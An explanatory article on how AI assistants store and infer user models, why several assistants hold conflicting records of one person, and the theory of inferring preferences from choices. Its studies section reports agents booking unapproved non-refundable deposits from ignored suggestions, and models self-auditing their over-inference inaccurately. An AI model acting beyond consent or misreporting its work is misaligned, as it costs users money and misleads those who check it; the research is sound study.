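# When several AI assistants form conflicting models of the same user

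## What a user model is, and why one person has several

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general assistants; others are built into work calendars, smart speakers or booking sites. At first, these assistants began every conversation with no information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, dates the change in ChatGPT to April 2024, when users could first ask it to remember a detail for later chats. Anthropic and Google have since added memory to their assistants.

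A *user model* is everything an assistant has stored or inferred about one person, including facts, preferences, habits and goals. Each assistant builds a separate model from its own conversations with that person, so someone who uses three assistants has three user models, and these may disagree.

Mara, an invented person, has three assistants. The one at work manages her calendar and has recorded "likes early starts". The one at home runs her alarms and deliveries and has recorded "avoids mornings". The third, a travel agent program, books her trips and has recorded "takes the cheapest flight, whatever the hour". Mara has a Monday meeting in Lisbon, and there is a flight at 6:10. Whether she takes it may depend on which program does the booking.

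### Records, preferences and scope

Each of those quoted phrases is a *memory record*, one stored statement about the user. The user model also includes the assumptions a program makes where it has no record. For example, the travel program has no record of where Mara likes to sit, so it will pick her seat based on a general assumption about travellers.

Suppose the work assistant's record comes from a message in which Mara wrote that she likes starting early and getting the planning meeting out of the way. That is a *stated preference*, one the user has expressed in words. The home assistant concluded that she "avoids mornings" because she snoozes her alarm at weekends and moves deliveries to the afternoon. That is an *inferred preference*, one that an assistant concludes from behaviour, context or general assumptions about people. The travel program also inferred its record, from four bookings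 in which she chose the cheapest fare, twice for a dawn departure.

The companies' own examples include both explicit statements and inferences. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests telling Gemini "Remember that I don't own a car", which is explicit. Some examples combine the two. In OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user once said they like Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. The user said they like Thai food, but ChatGPT would be inferring that they want it today.

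This distinction is different from the one between records the user asked for and records the assistant saved unprompted, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory records from the exported ChatGPT histories of 80 people. They searched the message before each record for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that", and found such a request in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without a detectable instruction, although the search would have missed requests in unusual wording. They also judged 84% of the records to be directly grounded in what the user had said. At least 80% of the records were therefore both unrequested and grounded in the user's own words, so an unrequested record is usually not a guess. The study covers the older system of saved notes, which OpenAI has since largely replaced.

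A record also has a *scope*, the contexts and period in which it holds, such as "at work" or "until June". Assistants often drop it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home to California, asks for takeaway, and gets a list of places in Singapore. The record was true when ChatGPT wrote it but no longer applied. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report a more serious problem from an audit of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The memory system tended to turn passing symptoms, mentioned once in a chat, into lasting diagnostic traits. They too studied the older system, with data from February 2026, and they used a language model to classify the health content.

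A record's *provenance* is a note of who stated or inferred it, when, and on what evidence. For the work assistant's record that Mara "likes early starts", the provenance would be "Mara wrote this on 3 March, about the weekly planning meeting". That note lets a reader guess at the record's scope instead of taking it as a general fact about Mara. Provenance can sometimes be recovered later. Dash and colleagues could trace every record to the message that triggered it because ChatGPT's export files link the two.

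Finally, a *conflict* occurs when two user models imply incompatible answers to the same question about the same person. The wording of the models doesn't reliably show whether they conflict. "Likes early starts" and "avoids mornings" are compatible if the first applies only on working days and the second only on Sundays. "Likes early starts" and "takes the cheapest flight, whatever the hour" sound compatible, but they lead to different choices when the cheapest flight leaves at two in the afternoon and a more expensive one leaves at seven in the morning.

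### How an assistant remembers

The language model inside an assistant keeps nothing from one session to the next. Training sets its internal numbers, and an ordinary chat does not change them. During a conversation, the model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time, and each new conversation starts with a fresh one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of work since 2022, calls a model without memory a "stateless text generator". Memory is software that engineers build around the model. It extracts information worth keeping from a conversation, stores it, retrieves it later, and places it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

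*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) sorts extraction methods by how much they process the conversation. The simplest method stores the raw messages with their timestamps. Another has a language model write a summary or extract keywords and tags. A third breaks each message into triples of subject, predicate and object, so Mara's message becomes something like "Mara – prefers – early meetings".

When a language model extracts the information, it follows written instructions, which can be surprisingly specific. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reprints a set for Mem0, a memory program for AI agents. In these instructions, the model is told to record the person's name, emotional states, future plans and specific dates, to pay attention to family planning, mental health and career goals, and to favor rich detail over general statements. Mara's remark about the planning meeting might well become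 a short paragraph on how she feels about her working day, whereas a calendar program with narrower instructions would keep only a start time.

A new record about a user may affect an old one, so a program has to decide how to store it. According to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Mem0 can add each candidate record, update an existing record, delete one, or do nothing. Suppose Mara writes in September, "Nothing before ten from now on, please." Updating the old record loses the history, but adding the new one and leaving the old one unchanged gives the assistant contradictory records. ChatGPT had this problem in practice. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that the older saved memories could contradict one another as well as become outdated. A conflict can therefore arise within a single assistant, although the company that runs it can at least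 see both records.

At the retrieval step, some systems skip selection and put the entire conversation history in the context window. This includes every relevant passage, but the model has to pick out what matters from a very long text. Others search the store when a request arrives, by matching words or comparing numerical representations of meaning, and pass on only the few best matches. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) compares both approaches and tests separately whether a system knows a preference and whether it acts on it. Separating the two is sensible because an assistant can hold the right record about Mara and still book the wrong flight if the search doesn't retrieve that record.

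In the last step, the software adds the retrieved records to Mara's request and gives the model the combined text. When she types "Get me to Lisbon for Monday's meeting", the travel program's model also receives the line about the cheapest flight. It does not receive the lines about early starts or mornings, because other companies store those.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

The three main general assistants have settled on rather different designs, and all three changed during 2026.

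ChatGPT now relies mostly on a synthesised summary of the user. The 2024 version wrote short notes during a chat, generally after a strong cue from the user. The current version uses a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to build the summary from many past conversations and keep it up to date, so that a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a past trip once July is over. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026. Users can go back to the older list of separate notes where that option exists.

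A ChatGPT user can read the summary, type corrections into it, or mark an item "Don't mention this again", which makes the item less likely to come up but leaves its source in place. OpenAI warns that the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on, and the list of sources that may appear under an answer can also be incomplete. Someone who opens the summary to find out why ChatGPT keeps proposing breakfast meetings may not find the reason. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, a saved memory, the original chat, a file and a connected app.

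Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes separate topics that Claude saves during a chat, each of which the user can open, edit or delete. An older design, which rewrote a single summary every 24 hours, is still used on some business accounts. By default, Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow it to. It never saves certain details, such as government ID numbers, even on request. Deleting a chat does not affect the topics saved from it.

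By design, Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, which is a workspace for one body of work. What it learns in one project stays out of the others and out of ordinary chats. Mara could therefore have several user models within a single product. A Claude project for her job and another for renovating her flat would hold different information about her mornings.

Gemini combines its own memory with linked account data. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it can draw on the user's instructions and on insights it generates from past chats. Eligible users can also connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and Search and Maps activity. Gemini's model of Mara can therefore contain preferences she never typed into a chat, inferred from the years of boarding passes in her inbox. Google notes that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when memory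 is on, so the same remark about an illness could shape Gemini's later answers but, under default settings, leave no record in Claude.

Until recently, Gemini users had little chance to inspect all this in one place. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on 10 November that Google had begun releasing a summary that groups what Gemini remembers under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete the details and view a history of changes. The feature is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge got it to work in a browser on a free account abroad. Editing the summary does not change the data in connected apps. Google told users in March 2026 that to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, they must delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect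 the app.

None of the three appears to read another's records by default. No company lists a rival's memory among its standard sources, and Anthropic and Google both describe transferring records as something users do themselves. Google's *Make the switch*, for example, invites people to upload a ZIP file of their chats from another provider. Two assistants can share raw evidence without such a transfer. If Mara connects her Gmail to both ChatGPT and Gemini, both can read the same boarding passes, but each will write its own record of what they show about her.

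### Three questions to keep apart

The disagreement between Mara's assistants about the 6:10 flight raises three questions, and each needs different evidence. Asking straight away which assistant is wrong about her treats them as one question.

One question is whether the records differ, meaning that they lead to different answers about the same choice. Anyone who can see the records and ask each assistant the same question can settle this without knowing Mara. Seeing the records is the harder part, because the summaries leave out so much.

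Comparing the records with each other can't show whether one of them is wrong, because that depends on facts about Mara. She may like early starts on working days and avoid mornings on all other days, in which case both records are true but neither includes the days it applies to. Or she may have taken those dawn flights because money was short that year, in which case the travel program's record reflects her finances more than her preferences. All three assistants could also agree and still be wrong.

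Whether the difference matters depends on the task. If the 6:10 is the only flight that reaches Lisbon in time, every program will book it and the disagreement won't affect Mara. If a 9:30 flight also arrives in time but costs forty euros more, the program she uses determines which flight she gets, and if the fare is non-refundable, she may find out too late to change it.

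## How each assistant builds a different record

Mara's assistants disagree about her mornings partly because they received different evidence. The work assistant had her message about early starts, while the home assistant had only her alarms and deliveries.

What an assistant learns about a user also depends on the questions it asks. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated user a request and one to three hidden preferences. The user answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the assistant had ten questions to discover the preferences. In one run, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, type of restaurant and then dietary restrictions, so it learned about the spice on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, local dishes and festivals,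 and reached diet only on its fifth. If the user had left after three questions, only GPT-4o-mini would have had a record of this preference. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but their records will still depend on what they ask.

### What gets written down

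Two assistants can receive the same remark and store different things. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with five language models. A user asks for help with an ordinary task, such as organising a garage or filling in a parking form, and mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then writes its own memory notes, with the same general instruction each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash recorded the remark in every episode, GPT-6 Luna in 99%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78%. When the user didn't make the remark, such notes appeared in at most 5% of episodes.

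The notes also omitted the remark's limited scope. One of Luna's notes began "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", and recommended gentle, reassuring language. The user had mentioned this once, in passing, but the note would apply equally to a question about a mortgage. All five models had the same instruction, whereas each company writes its own, so the test probably understates how much commercial assistants differ.

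Those instructions also determine whether a program may store its own conclusions. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions, which present themselves as a friend or partner, and four assistants for practical tasks. The companions more often stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, while the assistants used the same kind of memory to keep track of tasks. Feng and colleagues did not run the programs, so their findings describe how developers configured them. If Mara complained late at night about a report due on Friday, a companion might record that she is under strain and an assistant might record the deadline.

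ChatGPT stores both kinds of record. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each of their 2,050 records followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as having weak support or none. One person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible, but the person could have been making a playlist for someone else. The true share of unsupported records may be below 9%, because some records came from uploaded files that the rating model didn't see.

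### When the assistant's own suggestion becomes a preference

A transcript contains the assistant's words as well as the user's, and a memory program can confuse them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios to test for this. In each one, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, for example that it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The researchers wrote five versions of what happened next:

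- the user accepts the proposal;
- the user ignores it and asks about something else;
- the user accepts it for certain situations only;
- the user accepts it and later changes it;
- the assistant never makes the proposal at all.

The rest of the history and the later request that tested the agent stayed the same. This produced 800 tests, based on ten invented people with 18 conversations each. An agent scored a point on a pair of histories only if it acted without asking where the user had accepted the proposal and asked first where the user had ignored it. An agent that always asks, or never does, therefore scores nothing. Across four language models and four memory programs, the best combination got 23% of pairs right. When the models were given the complete conversations instead of stored memories, the best score was 14%.

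In one scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expires. LangMem, one of the memory programs, stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions", along with an example of a choice the user had never made. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents followed this supposed preference without checking.

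Other memory programs handled the same kind of exchange differently. In a smaller test with 40 scenarios, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the surviving records of ignored suggestions presented the suggestion as a general preference of the user. The share was 77% for LangMem, 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS. All three had processed the same conversations, so a user's apparent preferences depended heavily on which program recorded them.

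The researchers also tested Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete open-source agents that manage their own memory, running each on a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. The agents kept only 22% to 65% of ignored suggestions, but they recorded 86% to 100% of those they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 63% of all ignored suggestions became false facts when Hermes ran on Qwen, compared with 19% when it ran on DeepSeek, so changing the language model inside one agent made a threefold difference.

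Such a record can cost the user money. In another scenario, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically as soon as places opened up, but the user never agreed. Later, a campsite opened up that required a $95 non-refundable deposit. Agents running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen all asked for confirmation when they worked from the records MemOS had stored. When the researchers added only the text of the old suggestion to memory, all three agents made the booking. When the researchers also added that the user had never accepted the suggestion, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents asked for confirmation again, but the Gemini agent still made the booking.

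However, an accurate record did not guarantee cautious behaviour. In the 40-scenario test, agents using MemOS carried out 35% of the ignored suggestions, slightly more than the 30% for agents using LangMem, even though MemOS had hardly ever stored the suggestions as preferences.

Chen and colleagues wrote clear acceptances and clear changes of subject, but real conversations are often vaguer. They also examined 395 assistant proposals in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly agreed to 7% of the proposals and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases, they went along with the proposal without explicitly agreeing to it, which may be enough for the current task but is weak evidence of what they will want next month.

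The remedy they tested is a separate provenance ledger. It records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation show this. The software checks the ledger and the original dialogue before any action with consequences. With LangMem as the memory program, this remedy cut the Qwen agent's rate of unauthorised action from 44% to 8% and the DeepSeek agent's from 30% to 9%.

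### One remark, two starting points

Assistants also differ in what they assume about a person before any evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much this matters. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

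The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If someone who prefers early starts is three times as likely to make Mara's remark about starting early as someone who doesn't, the ratio is 3.

Two assistants can apply the rule correctly to the same remark and still disagree about whether a user is likely to prefer early starts, because they began with different probabilities. If one assistant starts at 0.5, perhaps because half its users schedule meetings before nine, its odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the other starts at 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25.

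More evidence brings the two assistants' estimates together, but slowly. After three independent remarks of the same strength, the sceptical assistant reaches 0.75, which the other reached after one remark. By then the other is at about 0.96. A repeated comment about the same meeting wouldn't count as independent evidence.

Stored notes exaggerate the difference. If both programs save any preference they consider more than 60% likely, then after one remark the first saves "likes early starts" and the second saves nothing. Anyone who compares the two memories later will see the preference stated as fact in one and missing from the other, with no sign that both records result from the same single remark.

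*Agentic-Priors* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to learning a user's preferences from their choices. It estimates the starting probabilities from data about a wider population where such data exist, and otherwise starts from an uninformed guess. Until the user makes a choice, the program's estimate of their preferences comes entirely from this starting point. Two companies using data from different customers would therefore start with different estimates for the same new user.

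The language models inside assistants follow the rule only loosely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that they generally violate it when they update beliefs within a conversation. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of seven models with freely downloadable weights, found that the larger ones identified types of user more accurately but could move to more extreme estimates than the evidence justified when judging whether a coin was biased. Real assistants may therefore disagree by more or less than the arithmetic predicts, but it shows that some disagreement would remain even if every assistant reasoned perfectly.

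### Filling the gaps

An assistant often needs to know something about a user that no record covers. It can ask, leave the matter out, or make an assumption. *Over-inference* means asserting something about the user that the evidence does not support. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark that measures it.

In one study, twelve models each carried out six tasks for 150 invented people. Each person had a profile of 15 attributes, but the models were given only three facts about them. For one persona, the facts were that he works as a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four classes. A grounded claim restates a revealed fact, and a reasonable one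 goes a single common-sense step beyond it. A stereotyped claim relies on assumptions about what people in some group are like, and a fabricated claim has no basis. Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference.

Every model over-inferred, at rates between 35% and 49%. On average, fabrication accounted for 31% of claims and stereotyping for 10.5%. The rate of over-inference varied more by task than by model. It was 27% when the user asked what birthday gift the assistant would buy them, because the model could draw on the user's climbing. It was 28.5% for a dating profile, 39% for a weekend itinerary, 40% for a guess at what stresses the user and 48% for a letter of recommendation. It reached 58% for a description of the user's home, about which the three facts revealed almost nothing.

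Stereotypes contributed too. The researchers had balanced the personas so that a third fitted common expectations about their occupation, a third defied them and a third did neither. Over-inference was 45% for the personas who fitted expectations and 37% for those who defied them, and it was higher for the first group in all twelve models.

These rates are probably high for everyday use. The models had instructions to be specific and personalised, which discourages answers like "I don't know what your flat looks like". The judge also counted assumptions built into the task as over-inferences, such as "you are planning a weekend trip" when the user had asked for an itinerary. The judge was a single language model, though one human annotator agreed with it on whether a claim was an over-inference for 95% of 400 claims.

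Sun and colleagues compared each model with the three facts, not with the other models, so the results don't show how often two models invent different things about the same person. Models that draw on the same stereotype might well agree. There is less reason to expect outright fabrications to match, and they were the larger share. An invented detail in an answer also becomes part of the user model only if the memory program saves it.

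If two assistants disagree about Mara, their own reports of how much they guess may be a poor guide to which one to trust. Sun and colleagues had each model audit its own answers, using the same four classes, and compared the results with the judge's. Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13%, but had the highest by the judge's count, 49%. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only twelve models, the 95% interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims, which would make their totals impossible to compare. The self-audit was more useful within a single model, where it could usually identify the worse answers, though how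 well it did so varied a lot.

| Model | Over-inference found by the judge | Over-inference the model reported | Inferred attributes stored after round 1 | After round 8 | Removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% | 8.0 | 53.5 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.1% | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.6% | 33.0% | 13.0 | 82.0 | 2.4% |
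| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5% | 45.4% | 19.0 | 102.5 | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 15.0 | 75.0 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 14.5 | 60.0 | 16.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6% | 49.0% | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0% |

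### What happens to old records

The last three columns of the table come from a pilot in which Sun and colleagues tracked the models' memories over eight rounds of conversation. Each model began with three facts about a persona, received one new message per round and updated a stored profile. After the first round, the models each held between 8 and 19 inferred attributes. By the eighth, GPT-5.5 held 125 and GPT-5.4-nano held 15.

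The models also differed in how much they kept. GPT-5.5 dropped 0.4% of its stored attributes each round, while GPT-5.4-nano dropped 82%. The nano model's profile stayed the same size, but most of its contents changed every round, though some of those changes may be rewording. Keeping nearly everything can preserve mistakes. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one persona in round 2 and still had it after the persona described, in round 7, visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it.

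The pilot used only two personas. The models were also instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which partly explains why the records grew. The differences between models are harder to explain by this instruction, since all twelve received it.

Chen and colleagues found a different trade-off when they inspected the memories of Hermes and OpenJarvis. After a user changed an arrangement, Hermes still held the outdated version in 27% to 47% of cases, depending on the language model, and OpenJarvis in at most 1%. But when a user limited an arrangement to certain situations, Hermes kept the limit in 59% to 73% of the records it stored, and OpenJarvis in only 4% to 11%. If Mara accepted early meetings "until June, and only with the Lisbon team", and in May moved them to ten o'clock, Hermes would be more likely to keep proposing the old time. OpenJarvis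 would probably have the new time but apply it to everyone. Memory programs can also lose all evidence that two records conflicted.

### Evidence on commercial assistants

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare the records that several commercial assistants hold on the same real people. One obstacle is access to the records. Zaman and Hoque discuss how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ, but when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini, they found no memory field like the one in ChatGPT's export, so they could not compare the three. The studies of real users' stored records described so far are all about ChatGPT.

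The closest substitute, *ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), uses two invented people with 83 personal attributes each, from diet and job to divorce and blood type. In June and July 2026, the researchers' software held the same ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika, without asking them to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history and left the memory in place. They checked any memory page the product offered, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods turned it up. They chose unusual values so that a lucky guess would be unlikely.

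| Assistant | Stored, by any method | Visible on the memory page | Mentioned when asked what it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 42% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 18% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 17% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% |

After the same conversations, ChatGPT had stored more than twice as many of the attributes as Claude. The assistants also stored different kinds of information. ChatGPT stored every attribute in a category of sensitive events that includes divorce and bankruptcy, and Gemini stored none of them. Claude stored all the financial attributes but no identifiers such as phone numbers. A user comparing memory pages would have missed much of this, since the pages for Gemini and Copilot were empty. Google released its memory summary for Gemini only after the test.

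The percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers asked repeatedly and counted an attribute as known if at least one answer was correct. Only 35% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about specific attributes were correct, so a user who asked once might conclude it knew far less. The test also covered only two personas and free accounts, and these products change quickly.

Jarin and colleagues counted the attributes each assistant held but did not test whether the assistants would give incompatible answers about a persona. They mostly found gaps, and a gap leads to a conflict only when an assistant fills it with an assumption. They also gave every assistant the same conversations, which removed one source of difference. Real people tell a work assistant and a companion app different things, so the records on a real person probably differ more than these did.

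## Why the same evidence leads to different conclusions

Suppose Mara's work assistant and her travel program had the same evidence about her, including every booking, alarm and message, and began with the same estimate of how common early risers are. They could still disagree for two reasons. First, many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so each program needs an assumption about how Mara makes decisions, and those assumptions may differ. Second, two language models may interpret the same written conclusion differently.

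### From choices to preferences

Economists and machine-learning researchers have both developed methods for inferring people's preferences from their behavior. In the machine-learning version, *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function gives each action or outcome a numerical value, which economists call a utility.

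People don't always choose the option they value most, so both fields need a rule that links utility to choice. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields, they arrived independently at the same one, the softmax rule. For a choice between A and B, it is:

**probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−consistency × utility gap))**

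The utility gap is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and e is about 2.718. Consistency measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never pick the worse option.

Suppose that when the fares are equal, Mara chooses a 9:30 flight over a 6:10 one 73% of the time. The rule gives 73% whenever consistency times the utility gap equals 1. A gap of 1 and a consistency of 1 fit, which would mean that Mara has a fairly strong preference but chooses erratically. A gap of 0.25 and a consistency of 4 also fit, which would mean that she has a mild preference but chooses carefully. More bookings at equal fares would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

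The difference matters when one flight costs more. Suppose one unit of utility is worth €40 to Mara. If the work assistant infers a gap of 1, it will pay up to €40 extra for the later flight. If the travel program infers a gap of 0.25, it will pay up to €10 extra. When the later flight costs €20 more, the work assistant books it and the travel program books the earlier one, although both inferences explain her past bookings equally well.

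In this case, better data would settle the disagreement. With a €20 difference in fare, the work assistant's estimates imply that Mara would still choose the later flight 62% of the time, while the travel program's estimates imply 27%. A couple of dozen such bookings would usually show which estimates are more accurate. But this assumes that the softmax rule is right and that Mara is equally consistent when money is involved.

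Without an assumption about the random part of Mara's choices, a program can't be sure which flight she prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that choosing an option more than half the time does not prove that a person prefers it on average. Suppose Mara prefers the later flight by 1 unit on 73% of trips and the early one by 4 units on the other 27%. Her average preference for the later flight is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4, or about −0.35, so a program that had to book the same flight every time should choose the early one, even though she usually turns it down. The softmax rule rules this out because it assumes that the random part is symmetric.

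Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times as additional evidence of preferences. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so if Mara badly needed the early flight on those trips, she would choose it quickly. If she chooses it slowly compared with the later flight, her usual choice does reveal her preference, however the randomness in her choices is distributed. If she chooses the early flight 73% of the time, the test is whether the share of her early-flight decisions already made is, at every point in time, at most 2.7 times the share of her late-flight decisions already made. A booking site could record these times, though a long pause might only reflect an interruption, such as a phone call.

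### Preferences and ways of deciding

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. People put things off, plan badly, and let irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay. A program might therefore try to learn both a person's preferences and how they make decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

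"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. It assumes that the observing program already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour.

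Mara snoozes her alarm at weekends. She may like sleeping in and act accordingly, or she may want to get up but lack the willpower. She may also hate sleeping in and always choose what she likes least. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits her behavior as well as the others do.

The usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann considered explanations that pair a person's goals with a way of acting on them, and measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out the pair. Because any pair can be used to compute the behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum, so a preference for simplicity favours them. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In another, the person gets a reward for doing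 exactly what they do in each situation.

An assistant also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Given a sensible account of Mara, it could reverse her preferences and her planner, so that the planner seeks the outcome the reversed preferences rank lowest. The new pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a sensible account would have to state how strong each bias is, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Even if they are wrong about this, the problem of the reversed preferences remains.

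In their view, a program needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. It cannot get these from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so they must share some of them.

Two companies could easily build in different assumptions. If one treats snoozing as a choice and the other treats it as a lapse, the first company's assistant could store "avoids mornings" and the second's "wants help getting up" from the same alarm log. Language models have probably absorbed many human assumptions from their training text, so they are unlikely to conclude that Mara hates everything she chooses. It is harder for them to judge whether snoozing is a choice or a lapse, because people disagree about that too. Asking her would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it a program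 has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

### What narrows the range

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much remains uncertain even after a program assumes how a person makes decisions. It considers several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. The paper uses the term *partial identifiability* to mean that the data rule out some reward functions but leave more than one.

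If the softmax rule is correct and the program has the right value for how consistently the person chooses, two kinds of uncertainty remain. One, called potential shaping, is mostly harmless. For example, a program could credit Mara with five points for reaching the airport and take them away when she leaves. Apart from a small adjustment for delay, the points cancel out, so her best choice stays the same.

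When an action has uncertain results, a program can move value from one possible result to another without changing its predictions, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose Mara's flight to Lisbon arrives on time nine times out of ten. The work assistant values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, which gives an average of 9. The travel program values them at 11 and −9, which also gives 9. Both value the train at 4, so both book the flight. Then a strike begins, and only half the flights arrive on time. The averages fall to 5 and 1, so the work assistant still books the flight, but the travel program switches to the train.

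Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities in a new environment differ from those in the old one, the values a program learned earlier may be completely wrong. Uncertainty about the reward function does no harm in the original environment, because all the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to the same actions there. Two assistants could therefore agree about Mara for years until her first unusual week.

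Extra assumptions or data can narrow the range. For example, researchers can fix the value of one option in every situation, such as by setting staying at home to zero. Given the person's beliefs and how much they discount the future, researchers can then calculate all the other values. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is not harmless. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but fail when circumstances change.

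A user's beliefs are also unknown. Mara may book dawn flights because she believes the later ones are always delayed. Researchers often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, but sometimes they can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that did this. The study assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their choices to infer what they believed about each type of serve.

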